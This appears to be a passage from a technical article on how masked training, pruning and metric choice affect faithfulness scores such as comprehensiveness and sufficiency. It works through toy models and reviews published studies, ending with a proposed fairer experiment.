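The rescaling partly works for models A and B. A's correct ranking gets a comprehensiveness score of 1, the maximum. For B, both rankings get the same score when the cues agree, so the formula gives 0/0. That is sensible, since neither cue should rank first, but it leaves no score to compare with A's.

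Rescaling also doesn't remove missingness bias. A search for the highest possible score will find any masked input that makes an ordinary network lose confidence, whether or not the missing features mattered. This raises the upper limit used for rescaling, which lowers the normalised comprehensiveness of the network's explanations. A network trained on masked inputs has fewer of these accidental drops in confidence, so its normalised score may be higher even if its explanations are no better.

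Scores can differ between models even when the explanation stays the same. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured the sufficiency of words that people had marked as reasons for a label, using four language models of similar size. Overall, BERT's scores were positive and ModernBERT's were negative. The marked words were the same, so the difference came from how the models used the remaining words or how they responded to fragments of text. Kamp and colleagues suggest renaming sufficiency "contextual impact" because it measures the effect of the words left out.

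They also found that models tended to be correct more often on inputs with high sufficiency scores, which are supposedly bad, although the pattern was weak or absent for some models. Arithmetic may explain part of this. Their worked example uses the probability of the correct label. If a model gives that label only 0.10 on the full text, the score can't exceed 0.10, so a wrong prediction like this can't produce a high score.

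### One fall with two readings

Researchers don't always agree on whether a measure should be high or low. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard directions for three measures: high comprehensiveness, low sufficiency and low infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the fall in the model's output by adding up the scores of the hidden features.

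Model A also does better on infidelity. Suppose the test uses inputs where the cues agree and hides the first cue, the second or both, each equally often. Scores of 0.40 and 0 match every change in A's output exactly. B's output falls by 0.088 when either cue is hidden and by 0.488 when both are, so no pair of scores can match all three changes. The best choice, 0.192 for each cue, is off by 0.104 in all three cases.

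The three measures can also disagree when the model stays the same. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of them can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which masked inputs to compare, and that the purpose of an explanation should guide those choices. For example, a bank that must tell an applicant the main reasons for refusing a loan needs a short list, so an evaluation should test lists of that length.

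The conflict over comprehensiveness is more direct, because researchers use the same formula and draw opposite conclusions. In their work on MCal, Sridhar and colleagues call comprehensiveness "sensitivity". In their main comparison, they treat a low value as good because it shows that the model can still work without the top-ranked features. Researchers usually treat a high value as good because it shows that the explanation identified features the model relies on. Sridhar and colleagues give both interpretations in their appendix.

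This quantity falls from 0.40 for model A to 0.088 for model B. Under the MCal reading, the drop correctly indicates that the model became more robust, whereas the usual convention would wrongly treat it as a sign that the explanations got worse. But the score alone can't distinguish a robust model from a wrong explanation. An explanation of A that named the second cue, which A ignores, would also score low, at 0.

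### What each kind of masking should do to the scores

Masking features at random and masking low-ranked features should change the scores differently, even if the attributions are equally accurate. The simplest example is the classifier with two identical sensors, each right nine times in ten.

Random masks hide each sensor equally often. Either reading alone is as informative as both, so the best prediction is 0.90 whichever sensor is visible. Masking the lower-ranked sensor moves all the weight to the other one. The table compares these outcomes with those of ordinary training, which ended with weights of 1.2 and 1.0. It uses zero as the reading of a hidden sensor.

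| Training | Only top sensor kept | Top sensor removed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random masks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-ranked masks | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

All three classifiers give 0.90 on complete inputs. Training with random masking spreads a classifier's reliance over redundant features, so it should lower comprehensiveness when the explanation leaves out some of those features. Training with low-ranked features masked concentrates reliance on the high-ranked ones, so it should raise comprehensiveness. Both kinds of training can improve sufficiency here, because one sensor carries all the information.

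When the two cues are independent, the second adds information, so ignoring it makes predictions worse. Random masking with true labels leads to model B. Suppose training instead always hides the second cue and adds a consistency loss with forward KL and λ = 1. A flexible network's best confidence is then 0.961 when the cues agree and 0.924 from the first cue alone, so sufficiency is 0.037, compared with 0.088 for B. As λ increases, the solution approaches model A.

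Training with low-ranked features masked doesn't determine the comprehensiveness score, because that test removes the top-ranked features, which this training always leaves visible. The network learns to handle the inputs used in the sufficiency test, but those used in the comprehensiveness test remain unfamiliar. A large fall in confidence when the top-ranked features are removed may therefore still come partly from that unfamiliarity.

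Some published results fit these predictions. Comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets when Hase and colleagues trained networks with random masks and searched for the best explanation. On film reviews, saliency guided training improved both scores for integrated gradients. Neither result establishes the cause, because a change in how the networks responded to masks could have had the same effect.

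### Raising scores without better explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* gives the clearest demonstration that scores can improve on their own. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.) Its researchers left a text classifier and its explanations unchanged, and added a second network to detect what kind of text had arrived:

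1. For a complete text, return the original classifier's output.
2. For a text containing only the explanation's words, return a confidence of 1 in the explained class.
3. For a text with those words removed, return a confidence of 0 in that class.

On film reviews, classification performance didn't change at all, but comprehensiveness rose sharply.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original classifier | With the added network |
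|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored better with the added network than LIME's explanations did without it. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident when it saw only the explanation.

The trick works because a network can easily recognise masked texts and treat them differently from complete ones. Training that rewards high confidence on selected features and low confidence without them encourages the same behaviour, even if nobody deliberately adds a detector. Ordinary training on random masks has no such reward, because every masked copy keeps its true label.

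Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, can also improve scores without any training on masked inputs. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that classify traffic signs and applied the ROAD test to three gradient-based attributions. On American signs, accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned networks than for the unpruned ones as the top-ranked pixels were removed. They conclude that pruning made the explanations more faithful.

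A more fragile network would produce the same curves. Pruning may remove redundancy, so that losing any given set of pixels does more damage. On the American signs, the accuracy of one architecture, VGG-16, fell from 97.6 per cent to between 91.3 and 95.4 per cent after pruning. Comparing each curve with one for random pixel removal from the same network would help to distinguish fragility from better pixel rankings. On German signs, the curves for pruned and ordinary networks overlapped. In most cases, pruning hardly changed a measure of how concentrated the attributions were, although Suwal and colleagues thought the pruned networks' maps looked clearer.

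Training can also favour the attribution method that later grades it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, fine-tuned vision transformers to rely on the same parts of an image after a flip or rotation. They used LIMA, a method that starts with a black canvas and repeatedly adds the image region that most increases a score. That score includes

f(selected regions only) + [ 1 − f(selected regions removed) ]

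which equals 1 plus comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Fine-tuning makes the matching regions of the transformed image rank in the same order, and pushes the network towards a confidence of at least 0.7 when it sees only the selected regions.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the smaller transformer's insertion area rose from 0.450 to 0.684 and its deletion area fell from 0.136 to 0.052. Both are large improvements, and accuracy fell by only 0.28 points. But Jiao and colleagues also used LIMA to compute these areas. The network had been trained on partial images like those in the test, so it may simply have become better at recognising a few regions on a black canvas.

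They used a second, gradient-based method, Grad-ECLIP, to check whether attributions fell on the labelled object. In the table, the pointing game measures how often an attribution hits the object, and the energy version measures how much of the attribution lies on it.

| Network and attribution | Pointing game, before → after | Energy version, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer, LIMA | 0.824 → 0.891 | 0.551 → 0.683 |
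| Smaller transformer, Grad-ECLIP | 0.866 → 0.864 | 0.740 → 0.750 |
| Larger transformer, LIMA | 0.834 → 0.863 | 0.555 → 0.669 |
| Larger transformer, Grad-ECLIP | 0.491 → 0.559 | 0.448 → 0.505 |

With Grad-ECLIP, the gains almost disappeared on the smaller transformer but carried over on the larger one, where the pointing-game gain was larger than with LIMA. Jiao and colleagues describe the transfer as partial. Both scores compare attributions with human labels, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

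A high score in the pointing game can easily mislead. Without the part of LIMA's score that tests removal, the smaller transformer reached 0.922, the highest result of any variant. But its selected regions covered 81 per cent of the image on average, so they were very likely to include the object. Its insertion area was 0.206, less than half that of the original network.

### Testing on a copy trained with masks

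*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a way to evaluate the scores themselves. It defines a score's diagnosticity as the probability that the more faithful of two explanations gets the better score. Choosing at random would give a diagnosticity of 0.5. It is hard to find pairs of explanations where we already know which one is more faithful.

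Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on such pairs, which they created by adding more and more noise to an attribution. F-Fidelity uses a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on randomly masked inputs. The score is the copy's accuracy on complete inputs minus its accuracy after randomly hiding a limited number of the top-ranked features, so a larger difference is better. A second version hides low-ranked features instead, so a smaller difference is better.

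The next table gives the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the score from removing high-ranked features, for a ResNet on CIFAR-100. A perfect test would give −1, since the score should fall as noise increases.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

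For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity ranked them mostly correctly, so fine-tuning on masks can make a removal test more reliable. For SmoothGrad-Squared, limiting the removal was enough without fine-tuning. On two text datasets, plain removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that tolerate missing features.

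Model A shows the main problem with testing explanations on a fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning uses true labels and sometimes hides the first cue, so the copy can reduce its errors by learning to use the second. If it learns this fully, it becomes model B, and hiding either cue leaves its accuracy at 90 per cent. The correct explanation of A and one that names the cue A ignores would then both score zero.

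Comparing the two networks on complete inputs would reveal the change here, because A and B give different probabilities. If the sensors were identical, however, the copy could rely on different sensors from the original and still match its output on every complete input.

Using the true label can also penalize a correct explanation. Suppose the copy misclassifies a photograph because of a watermark, and the explanation correctly identifies the watermark as the cause. Hiding the watermark corrects the prediction, so F-Fidelity gives the explanation −1, the worst possible score. Checking whether the prediction changes would avoid this.

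The limit on removal can also produce a low score when the text is redundant. If an explanation highlights 40 equally informative words and the test hides ten at a time, the remaining 30 may be enough to keep the prediction the same. Zheng and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions, that the score can be used to find how many features belong to the most influential group. Their proof assumes that the attribution already ranks the features correctly, so it can't be used to check the ranking.

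### A fair test

To test whether masked training makes explanations more faithful, researchers need a standard that doesn't rely on masking. They can flip one of the two cues instead, because the cues sometimes disagree in ordinary data, so the changed input is still complete and familiar. On an input where the cues agree, flipping the first lowers A's output from 0.90 to 0.10 and B's from 0.988 to 0.50. Flipping the second also lowers B's output to 0.50 but leaves A's at 0.90. The correct explanation is therefore that A uses only the first cue and B uses both.

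A fair experiment could apply this to images or text:

1. Plant several cues that each predict the label imperfectly and make their errors independent. Include every combination in the data.
2. Train the same architecture in the ordinary way, with random masks and with low-ranked masks. Test each kind of masking with and without a consistency loss, and give every network the same number of updates.
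3. Repeat each kind of training with several random seeds.
4. Flip the cues in complete inputs to find out which ones each network uses. Do this separately for every network, since two seeds may lead to different choices.
5. Compare attributions with these measured effects, and include a random ranking. Use at least one attribution method that played no part in training.
6. Report accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration on complete inputs. (A network is well calibrated if its predictions at 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time.)

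Several seeds are necessary because equally good models can have different scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well on the same data. On a housing dataset, SHAP's AOPC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the set. A gain of 0.10 from one masked-trained network could therefore be ordinary variation between models.

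Calibration matters because rescaling a model's logits changes these scores and the size of sufficient subsets. When the cues agree, halving every logit lowers A's comprehensiveness from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises B's from 0.088 to 0.15, although each model uses the same cues as before. A calibration check would detect this change, which doesn't affect accuracy.

Planted cues are less useful when two features are exact copies of each other. The two never differ in ordinary inputs, so flipping only one produces an unfamiliar input, and the test loses its advantage over masking. A network may also process a few artificial cues more simply than it processes natural photographs or long documents. Within those limits, the test would support the claim that masked training makes explanations more faithful if attributions matched the measured effects more closely across seeds, without a loss of accuracy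 or calibration that could account for the difference.
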